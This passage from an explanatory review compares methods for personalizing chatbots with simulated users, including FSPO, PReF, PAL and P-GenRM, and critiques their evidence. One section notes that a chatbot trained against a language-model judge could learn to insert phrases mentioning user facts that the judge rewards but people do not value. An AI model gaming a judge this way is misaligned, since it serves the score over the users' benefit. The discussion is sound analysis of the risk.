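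score = log(the chatbot's probability for the token) + λ · (the user's reward for the token)

The token with the highest score is added to the response, and λ sets how strongly the reward model influences the wording. To test a method, the researchers scored whole responses this way and checked whether the user's chosen response scored higher than the rejected one. The table gives the results on TL;DR with a 1.7-billion-parameter chatbot, the largest they used for that dataset.

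| Method | Reward model alone | Combined with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| Separate small network for each user | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Pooled reward model | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| Chatbot without a reward model | – | 64.6% |

Every reward model in the table except LoRe made the combined score less accurate than the chatbot's own probabilities. The separate networks were the second most accurate alone but the second least accurate when combined with those probabilities. A likely reason is that most of these reward models learned to score complete responses, while guiding a chatbot requires useful scores for unfinished ones.

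A reward model's accuracy at ranking two existing responses doesn't show that a chatbot guided by it will write a good one. Rezk and colleagues therefore built a benchmark, Pref-LaMP, from researchers' abstracts and the titles they gave their papers. A method learns from an author's earlier titles, the chatbot writes a title for a new abstract, and the score depends on how closely the chatbot's title matches the real one. Methods whose reward models differed by 20 points in accuracy produced titles of almost the same quality.

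Showing the chatbot some of the author's earlier preferences worked better than any reward model once the chatbot had at least 3 billion parameters. With 7 billion, selecting the most relevant examples beat the best reward model by about 3 points on ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words. Dong and colleagues had found a similar retrieval approach to be the worst of the eight they tested. The two results don't contradict each other, because Dong and colleagues used an older language model and asked it to predict choices rather than write text. But a developer who had relied on their result would have discarded the approach that did best here.

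Pref-LaMP is an imperfect test of personal taste because a paper's title depends mostly on what the paper is about, and a reader may like a title that shares few words with the original. Pref-LaMP still shows that a simulated test should score the responses a method produces, as PersonalLLM does, and not only how well the method predicts choices.

### Training on personas for real people

In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot on the choices of users simulated from written personas, then had real people compare its responses with those of other models. Their method, few-shot preference optimization, gives a language model a few of a user's earlier choices and a new question, and trains it to favour the response that user chose. Training on many different users teaches the model to infer a person's taste from a few choices. Eight choices between two responses have 256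 possible outcomes, so they can distinguish at most 256 kinds of user.

In an extended version, the model first writes a description of the user based on those choices, then uses it to answer the question.

The researchers generated over a million synthetic preferences in three domains: reviews of films and books, explanations for people with different levels of education, and general questions. The last domain, called Roleplay, has 1,500 personas based on combinations of age, gender and location. They wanted the data to be diverse, so that the model would be exposed to many tastes, and structured, so that each user's choices would be consistent.

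To make the responses diverse, they had a language model list several viewpoints on a question and write an answer from each. For a question about learning to cook, one answer might recommend online videos, another a recipe book and a third a class. Increasing the sampling temperature from 0.3 to 1 reduced the average similarity between responses only from 0.96 to 0.94. Writing from different viewpoints reduced it to 0.78, and using several language models reduced it further to 0.71.

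Structure required more detailed personas. If a profile doesn't mention diet, the judge might choose a vegan recipe for that person in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. GPT-4o went through a set of questions for each persona and looked for choices the profile didn't settle. When it found one, it picked a response at random and added a fact to the profile that would lead a later judge to the same choice. The judge then used the finished profile to label all of that persona's preferences.

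This made the judge's choices much less random. Their average entropy fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, where an even split between two responses is 0.69. If every comparison were equally uncertain, the judge would have gone from giving its most common answer about 66% of the time to 97%.

The random choices also help make the personas less stereotyped. If GPT-4o always predicted what a 70-year-old woman would like, every such persona would get the tastes that the model treats as typical. A random choice can give her an unexpected taste, which the profile then explains. However, a language model asked to choose at random may not do so, and it still selects which fact to add. The three sample personas printed in the paper, an Asian artist, a Swiss financial analyst and an African environmental activist, all favour natural or sustainable options. This suggests that some of the model's assumptions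 remain, though three examples are weak evidence.

Singh and colleagues also regenerated data when personas disagreed too much, because a model can learn about one user from another only if their tastes overlap. They concluded that diversity and structure were both crucial for real users. They found that the two steps made the data more diverse and consistent, but didn't report how often people preferred a chatbot trained without either step. Their experiments with the training data varied only its quantity. With a tenth of the preferences, the chatbot won 70.1% of comparisons on new simulated users, compared with 82.6% with all the preferences. With one earlier choice per user instead of eight, it won 65.7%.

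### What happened when people judged the responses

The chatbot's win rate with simulated users averaged 87% across the three domains. The human study tested only the Roleplay version. The table shows how often a simulated Roleplay user preferred each method's response to one from the original model, Llama 3.2 3B.

| Method | Win rate with simulated users |
|---|---|
| Original model shown the user's earlier choices | 63.2% |
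| VPL | 67.3% |
| Training on pooled preferences | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written description of the user | 90.3% |
| Original model given the real profile | 90.9% |

For the human study, Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people on Prolific, evenly split by gender and continent. Each person first chose between two responses to each of nine questions. They then compared FSPO's personalized response with another model's on 11 new questions. The researchers kept the responses similar in length, formatting and number of viewpoints, so that people wouldn't choose for those reasons.

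People preferred FSPO's response to the original model's 68.2% of the time (reported margin ±1.9 points). Against a model trained to imitate the varied responses in the dataset, FSPO won 72.3% of the time (±1.3 points). The abstract summarizes the two results as a 70% win rate.

These margins probably make the result look more certain than it is. The first is close to the standard error for 550 independent judgments (50 people answering 11 questions each). But judgments on the same question are not independent, because one response may simply be better. If FSPO's true win rate varied between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points, an average over 11 questions would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. FSPO would still clearly be ahead of the original model, but its true win rate on similar questions could be from about 59% to 77%.

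FSPO's advantage over the original model shrank with real people. Its win rate was 33 points above an even 50% with simulated users, but only 18 points above with real people. If the study with real people used the version of FSPO that writes a description of the user, its lead with simulated users was 40 points. Roughly half of the simulated improvement carried over to real people, which is encouraging for a chatbot that knew so little about each person.

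It is less clear how much of this improvement came from personalization. In the simulation, training on pooled preferences, with no information about the individual user, raised the win rate to 72.4%. That gain over the original model was about two thirds of FSPO's. The human study didn't include this pooled model, so it can't rule out that some people preferred FSPO's responses because they were better for everyone.

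Showing people responses personalized for somebody else would help separate the two effects, much as swapping profiles would for PERSONA. This control would have taken little extra work here, because everyone answered the same opening questions and the researchers had already generated responses for every possible combination of answers.

The questions were also favourable to personalization. Most were requests for advice on matters where tastes differ, such as what to do at the weekend, and the researchers avoided political and moral topics. They call the study preliminary.

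Singh and colleagues also tested FSPO on PRISM, which has many controversial topics. It predicted 82.8% of held-out preferences, compared with 61.7% for training on pooled preferences. This is hard to reconcile with the PRISM results from Rezk and colleagues, in which a pooled reward model beat every personalized method. The two studies used different models and may have prepared the data differently, and Singh and colleagues describe their test only briefly, without reporting the number of users or a margin of error. The test measured how well FSPO predicts choices, so it doesn't show whether PRISM's participants would like the chatbot's responses.

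A fair comparison of the two approaches requires an equivalent human study for mixture users. FSPO requires only a record of choices, so a researcher could train one copy of a chatbot on mixture users' choices and another on persona users' choices, using the same prompts and responses. Real people would then compare both with a chatbot trained on pooled preferences. Until then, the evidence that PersonalLLM is useful for developing real systems is indirect. For example, the personalized reward model ranked first on both PersonalLLM and TL;DR.

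### When the judge likes personalization more than people do

A persona user's judge may reward responses that look personalized without being more useful. Zhang and colleagues studied this in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, using real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. They tested how well models extract facts about a user, decide which ones matter for a new question, and use them in a response.

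Language models marked far more facts as relevant than people did. Three human annotators each marked about 20% of the facts as relevant to a given question, while five language models marked between 40% and 60%. For example, one small model's explanation was that a question about musical scales should get a different answer because the user was creative. After the researchers trained the model on human judgments, its explanation was that a basic definition should stay the same. The models' judgments also matched each other more closely than they matched people's.

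In the final test, the models wrote personalized responses using only the facts that most annotators had considered relevant. Annotators and models then compared each of these responses with a generic one on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral and scores above 3 mean the rater preferred the personalized response.

| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.18 | – |
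| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

People's average rating was only just above neutral, and all five language models overestimated the benefit of personalization. The models' low correlations with people's ratings are not as bad as they look, because the annotators' ratings had an average correlation of only 0.33 with each other. Llama's ratings correlated best with people's but were also the most inflated, so a judge can be relatively good at ranking responses and still greatly exaggerate how much personalization helps.

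Several open models gave higher ratings to responses that mentioned a fact about the user, with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning". The annotators showed almost no preference for such phrases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave responses containing them lower ratings. Models that used these phrases more often in their own responses also tended to favor them more as judges, although this pattern is based on only five models. If a developer used one model as both the chatbot and the judge, training could make the chatbot use these phrases more often without benefiting users.

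Mixture users avoid this problem because their base reward models aren't given a profile. A base model may score a response higher or lower because of how such a phrase sounds, but it can't reward the response for mentioning the right hobby.

The annotators in this study judged responses on behalf of anonymous WildChat users, so their ratings may differ from the ones those users would have given. Singh and colleagues' participants judged responses meant for themselves, which makes that study more direct evidence. The two results are also compatible. FSPO learned from choices between complete responses, while the models in Zhang and colleagues' study had to work a list of facts into an answer, which makes awkward personalization more likely.

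### Do profiles from real posts help?

Another way to make persona users more useful for real people is to base their profiles on real behavior. Li and colleagues tested this by training language models on synthetic data made with either 826 profiles from Bluesky posts or profiles invented by a language model. They tested the trained models on recommendations, scored against real users' likes and dislikes, and on open-ended questions, scored by a language model. The table averages the results for three Qwen models and one Gemma model. It leaves out a fifth model, Olmo3 7B, which answered "No" to almost every recommendation question before training. F1 measures how accurately a model identifies the items that users liked, with 1 as the best score.

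| Profiles used in training | Films (F1) | Books (F1) | News (F1) | Open-ended questions (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 6.7 |
| Invented profiles | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 7.0 |
| Profiles from real posts | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 7.6 |

The improvements for films and books are the stronger evidence because real people supplied the correct answers. Real posts had no advantage for news. Training reduced accuracy on a music dataset, perhaps because few profiles mentioned music.

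The scores for open-ended questions are weaker evidence. The same language model, GPT-OSS-120B, extracted the profiles, generated the training data and judged the answers, so its scores may be biased towards its own standard of good personalization. Li and colleagues report that these scores closely matched human ratings in a separate check. However, they also found that the trained models sometimes personalized answers that should have stayed factual, such as one about hazardous incidents that brought in the user's interest in *Barbie*.

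The invented profiles were also a fairly weak alternative. The researchers generated them with a simple prompt to isolate the effect of using real posts, and the profiles varied much less in age, employment and nationality than PRISM's participants. Some of the advantage of real posts in the table may therefore come from more varied profiles, which Singh and colleagues obtained without using any real person's posts.

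## Can weights and written profiles be combined?

Mixture users and persona users differ in what represents the user (numbers or text) and in what scores the responses (fixed reward models or a judge that reads about the user). A researcher can choose each separately, which gives four combinations.

| | Fixed reward models score the responses | A judge scores the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers represent the user | Mixture user | Judge told how much the user values each quality |
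| Text represents the user | Profile converted into weights | Persona user |

A language model acting as a judge can use numbers in its prompt. *P-GenRM* had OpenAI's o3 predict the choices of PRISM's participants, changing only the information about the participant in the prompt.

| Information about the participant | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.4% |
| Self-description | 63.2% |
| Demographics | 63.3% |
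| Numeric weights on qualities such as factuality and creativity | 63.6% |
| Persona inferred from earlier choices | 64.0% |
| Participant's instructions on how an AI should answer | 64.2% |
| Weights, persona and instructions together | 66.2% |

Numbers did about as well as text. Each kind of information added less than two points on a sample of 15% of the dataset, so their ranking may be due to chance.

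Different scorers can also use the same representation of a user. The method in *EpiPersona* (2026) compresses a user's earlier feedback into numbers and combines them with the current conversation. One version then describes the user's preference in words, which a judge can use, and the other outputs a score directly.

### A profile turned into weights

Fixed reward models can't interpret a profile, so a person or a language model first has to convert it into weights. Suppose a nurse's profile says that she works nights and wants brief, practical answers. A language model gives her weights of 0.4 on brevity, 0.5 on practicality and 0.1 on warmth. She asks how to sleep during the day, and reward models for these three qualities score two responses out of 10. (All the numbers are invented.)

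| Response | Brevity | Practicality | Warmth | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a list of four steps | 9 | 7 | 2 | 7.3 |
| B: a sympathetic, detailed plan | 4 | 8 | 9 | 6.5 |

The simulated nurse chooses A. If her weight on warmth rises to 0.3 and the others stay the same, the totals become 7.7 for A and 8.3 for B, and she chooses B. (The weights now add up to 1.2, but dividing them all by 1.2 would not change which total is higher.) Her choice switches from A to B at a warmth weight of about 0.21.

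The nurse's profile doesn't mention warmth, so the language model had to guess how much weight to give it, and that weight decides the outcome. A model judging as an ordinary written persona has to make a similar guess, but nobody can see it. When the weights are explicit, a researcher can see the number, correct it, or vary it to create nurses who differ only in how much they value warmth.

### Learning the base functions from choices

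Another combination keeps the weighted sum but learns the base functions from many users' choices, instead of taking whatever existing reward models happen to reward. PReF, the method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, gives user i the score

r_i(x, y) = Σ λ_ij · φ_j(x, y)

where φ_j is a learned base function and λ_ij is the user's weight on it. Unlike PersonalLLM's weights, these can be negative and don't have to add up to 1.

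Training starts with a table that has a row for each user, a column for each pair of responses, and the user's choice in each cell. Singular value decomposition, which approximates a large table as the product of two smaller ones, produces a few numbers for each user and a few for each pair. A small language model learns to produce the pairs' numbers from the text, so the base functions also work on new responses. Further training adjusts this model and the users' weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Starting from random numbers instead made the results vary much more between training runs.

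For a new user, the base functions stay fixed and only the weights need fitting. PReF picks each question to reveal as much as possible about them. If the first few pairs differed mainly in length, the user's weight on length is already fairly certain, so the next pair should differ in something else. More exactly, let d be the list of gaps between two responses' base scores. PReF looks for the pair with the largest value of

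dᵀ H⁻¹ d

where H is a matrix that records how much the earlier answers revealed about each combination of weights. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. A separate reward model trained on one user's choices alone needed over 500.

PReF needs many users to judge the same pairs of responses, which real datasets rarely provide, so the researchers learned its base functions from simulated users with written personas. They drew on seven pairs of opposite traits, such as verbose or concise and polite or rude, to create 84 users with two traits each, and GPT-4o made the users' choices. After 20 choices from a new simulated user, PReF's responses beat the original model's 85% of the time, compared with 80% for VPL and 61% for PAL.

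The researchers then used the same base functions, learned from persona users, for 28 real volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in scientific and technical fields at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer made 15 choices, which set only their weights on those functions, and then compared 15 personalized responses with GPT-4o's ordinary ones. The personalized responses won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%.

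This study lacks the same control as the FSPO study. PReF's response was the highest-scoring of many revisions of GPT-4o's answer, and volunteers compared it with the unrevised answer, so a revision chosen for the average user might also have won more than half the comparisons. Some volunteers nearly always preferred the personalized response. Others were close to indifferent, perhaps because the seven pairs of traits left out what mattered to them.

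Learned functions may also have no clear meaning. Suppose one function measures brevity, b, and another measures warmth, m. A user with weights of 0.6 and 0.2 gives a response the score 0.6b + 0.2m. Training could instead produce the functions b + m and b − m, and the same user would then have weights of 0.4 and 0.2. Every score would be the same, but neither weight would measure how much the user values brevity. To interpret PReF's functions, the researchers found the main directions in which the scores varied and had GPT-4 compare the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each. It suggested labels such as "Informal vs. Formal", which matched traits the researchers had built into the data. With real people's choices, there would be no known traits to check the labels against.

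*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticizes this family of methods, which includes LoRe, for giving each user one definite set of weights. The weights of a user who has made three choices look as certain as those of a user who has made fifty. PReF does estimate this uncertainty to choose its questions, but ignores it when scoring responses.

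### Ideal points and prototypes

PAL builds on a psychological model from 1950, in which each person has an ideal and prefers whichever option is closer to it. In the version published as *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the score can be written as

r_i(x, y) = −‖f(x, y) − f(a_i)‖², with a_i = Σ w_ik · p_k

Here f is a learned mapping that puts similar responses close together, and a_i is the user's ideal point. The ideal point is a weighted average of K prototypes, p_1 to p_K, which all users share. As in PersonalLLM, the weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

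This formula can represent a preference for a moderate amount of something, which a weighted sum of named qualities can't. Suppose responses differ only in length and the two prototypes are 100 and 500 words long. A user with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 has an ideal length of 200 words, and prefers a 250-word response to one of 100 or 500 words. But no weights produce an ideal of 50 words. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which applies to anyone whose taste lies outside the prototypes' range.

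A second form of PAL replaces each prototype with a function g_k of the prompt. The user's score is then

r_i(x, y) = Σ w_ik · ⟨f(y), g_k(x)⟩

where the angle brackets measure how closely the response matches what prototype k favours for that prompt. This is the formula for a mixture user, with learned base functions in place of existing reward models.

Because the prototypes are shared, each person has to make fewer choices. Chen and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of PAL, that the number needed grows with K once enough other users have supplied data. Without prototypes, it would grow with the size of a response's representation, which is usually far larger. In their experiment with the TL;DR summaries, PAL used ten choices from each new user to predict that user's other choices with 91.6% accuracy.

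That experiment used a version of TL;DR in which a majority of users prefer longer summaries and a minority prefer shorter ones, rather than the real annotators' choices. An earlier version of the paper, *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024), reports results for the annotators' own choices. Accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype (which gives everyone the same ideal), 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten, so modelling several tastes raised accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. The two versions of the experiment also used different models.

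Chen and colleagues blame the data. The annotators followed strict instructions, and the project kept only those who agreed well enough with its researchers. Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between generated images, has a similar problem. When different people judged the same pair in its training data, they disagreed on only 701 of 12,487 pairs (about 6%).

PRISM contains more disagreement, but Rezk and colleagues found that PReF and PAL both predicted choices there less accurately than the better pooled reward model. A method that learns the base functions doesn't depend on ten existing reward models. But it needs choices from people who disagree and who judged the same responses, and few datasets have both.

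### Turning a profile into scoring criteria

P-GenRM uses a language model for the conversion in the nurse example. The model reads three of the user's earlier choices and anything the user has said about the answers they want. It then writes a short persona suited to the current question, lists criteria with weights, and scores each response against them. It can choose new criteria for each question.

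The researchers trained Llama models for this in three stages. They first trained the models on filtered worked examples written by o3. They then used reinforcement learning, giving a model up to 0.5 points for covering the user's known preferences, as judged by a language model, and 1 point for scoring the chosen response higher. The last stage used increasingly difficult pairs of responses and rewarded only the correct choice.

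The criteria can change with the topic, unlike a mixture user's weights. For one PRISM participant who asked for music recommendations, the weights were 30 for helpfulness, 20 for factuality and 10 for creativity, with the other 40 points spread over four more criteria. When the same person asked about moral responsibility, creativity was no longer a criterion and "Philosophical Engagement" received 15.

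The second analysis also contains a visible mistake. It records that the participant's weight on values rises to 30 for ethical topics, then sets that weight to 5. A persona user's judge could make the same error without leaving a trace.

The table gives the results with Llama 3.1 8B on the real users' choices that Ryan and colleagues selected from Chatbot Arena and PRISM.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
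|---|---|---|
| Judge with no profile | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| PAL | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| Judge prompted to write criteria, without training | 62.2% | 58.3% |
| Pooled reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Pooled reward model given an inferred persona | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM with extra computation | 75.9% | 68.1% |

P-GenRM beat the pooled reward model on both datasets, which none of the profile-based judges described earlier did. The paper's main reported gain of 2.31% matches P-GenRM's average lead, in percentage points, over the reward model with an inferred persona across both datasets and two model sizes. On Chatbot Arena, its lead over that model is not much larger than the reported margin of error of about 2 points for each method.

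The extra computation adds about 3 points. P-GenRM writes several analyses of the same user and averages the scores, which reduces the effect of any one bad guess. It also uses the preferences of similar users. To find them, the researchers converted the written analyses into vectors and sorted these into 50 groups. The final score is

score = average over m analyses of the user + average over n similar users

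The best result used 16 analyses and eight similar users. Most of the gain seems to come from repeating the analysis, since 32 analyses with no similar users reached 75.6% and 67.7%. Raising the number of similar users from eight to 16 eliminated the gain.

Another result is better evidence that P-GenRM responds to the individual. When it scored responses using only the preferences of eight similar users, accuracy fell to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM. This resembles the swapped-profile test that several earlier studies lacked, and it is demanding because the other users were chosen for their similarity. P-GenRM also did about as well on small groups of users as on large ones, averaging 65.2% accuracy on PRISM when every group counted equally.

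But correct predictions don't show that the weights are right. In the nurse example, any weight on warmth below 0.21 leads to the same choice, so we can't tell from that choice whether the nurse dislikes warmth or mildly enjoys it. The criteria can be inspected, but a language model inferred them from three choices, and the users never confirmed them. P-GenRM is also slower than a model that outputs a score directly, because it has to write an analysis first.

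### Giving the profile to a reward model

The simplest way to combine weights and profiles is to put the profile into a reward model's input, next to the prompt and response. This requires no list of qualities and no written analysis, and in principle the model can learn tastes that no fixed set of weights captures. Zollo and colleagues did this with FsfairX but didn't train it to use the personas.

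Adding a profile without such training can make a reward model worse. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the profiles consist of a user's past questions, and reward models performed worse with these inserted directly than with no profile. A list of old questions contains little information about what the user wants now, and a reward model that has never seen such a list hasn't learned how to use it. The paper also tests having a planner first turn the profile into scoring rubrics, and training reward models specially for the task. It presents these methods as simple baselines that leave considerable room for improvement.

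A reward model may not learn to use the profile in training. It can predict many choices from the responses alone, as GPT-4 can on PRISM, and it needs the profile only when users with different profiles make opposite choices between the same responses. This may be why adding inferred personas changed the accuracy of Ryan and colleagues' reward model so little.

Researchers can generate training data of this kind, but it may be less varied than its size suggests. Tao and colleagues built 1,700 personas for PersonaFeedback and set aside 1,500 of them for training models. They made all 1,700 by expanding the profiles of 20 real people with randomly combined details about habits, travel and shopping.

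A reward model that takes written profiles as input takes less compute to run than a judge that writes out its reasoning, but it keeps the persona user's main weakness. Its single score doesn't show how it interpreted the profile, so a researcher can detect a misreading only by changing the profile and seeing which choices change.

### Predicting real users and creating new ones

The evidence for these combinations mostly concerns prediction. PReF, PAL and P-GenRM are each used to predict a person's next choices from their earlier ones. Simulating a population also requires creating new users, in realistic proportions, for whom no choices exist.

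The same papers do create users, but for narrower purposes. PReF's 84 persona users supplied training data. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues created between two and six groups of 10,000 users each, based on interests such as art, mathematics and sport. Everyone in a group agreed with the same statements. PAL's accuracy approached 100% when it had enough data and as many prototypes as there were groups. This shows that PAL can recover distinct groups when they exist, but not that real people form such groups.

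A researcher could create more realistic simulated users by fitting weights to thousands of real people and drawing new sets of weights from the resulting distribution. The simulated users would differ along dimensions on which real people disagree. Community Alignment would be a good source of data because many of its participants judged the same responses.

However, weights fitted to a few choices contain a lot of error, which makes people seem more varied than they are. Suppose people's true weights on brevity have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the fitting adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.4. The fitted weights then have a standard deviation of 0.5, and their variance is nearly three times the true one. Simulated users drawn from them would disagree too much. PReF's training pulls uncertain weights towards zero, which could instead make users too similar. A researcher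 would therefore need to estimate the size of the error and correct for it before drawing simulated users.

Users could also come from invented profiles. A language model could read each profile once and convert it into weights on named qualities, as in the nurse example. For 10,000 users with 50 choices each, that takes 10,000 readings and one set of quality scores for each response, instead of 500,000 judgments. The users would have readable profiles and perfectly repeatable choices, but their criteria could not change from one question to the next, as they can in P-GenRM. No published study seems to have created a population in either of these ways and compared it with people whose choices were not used in the fitting.
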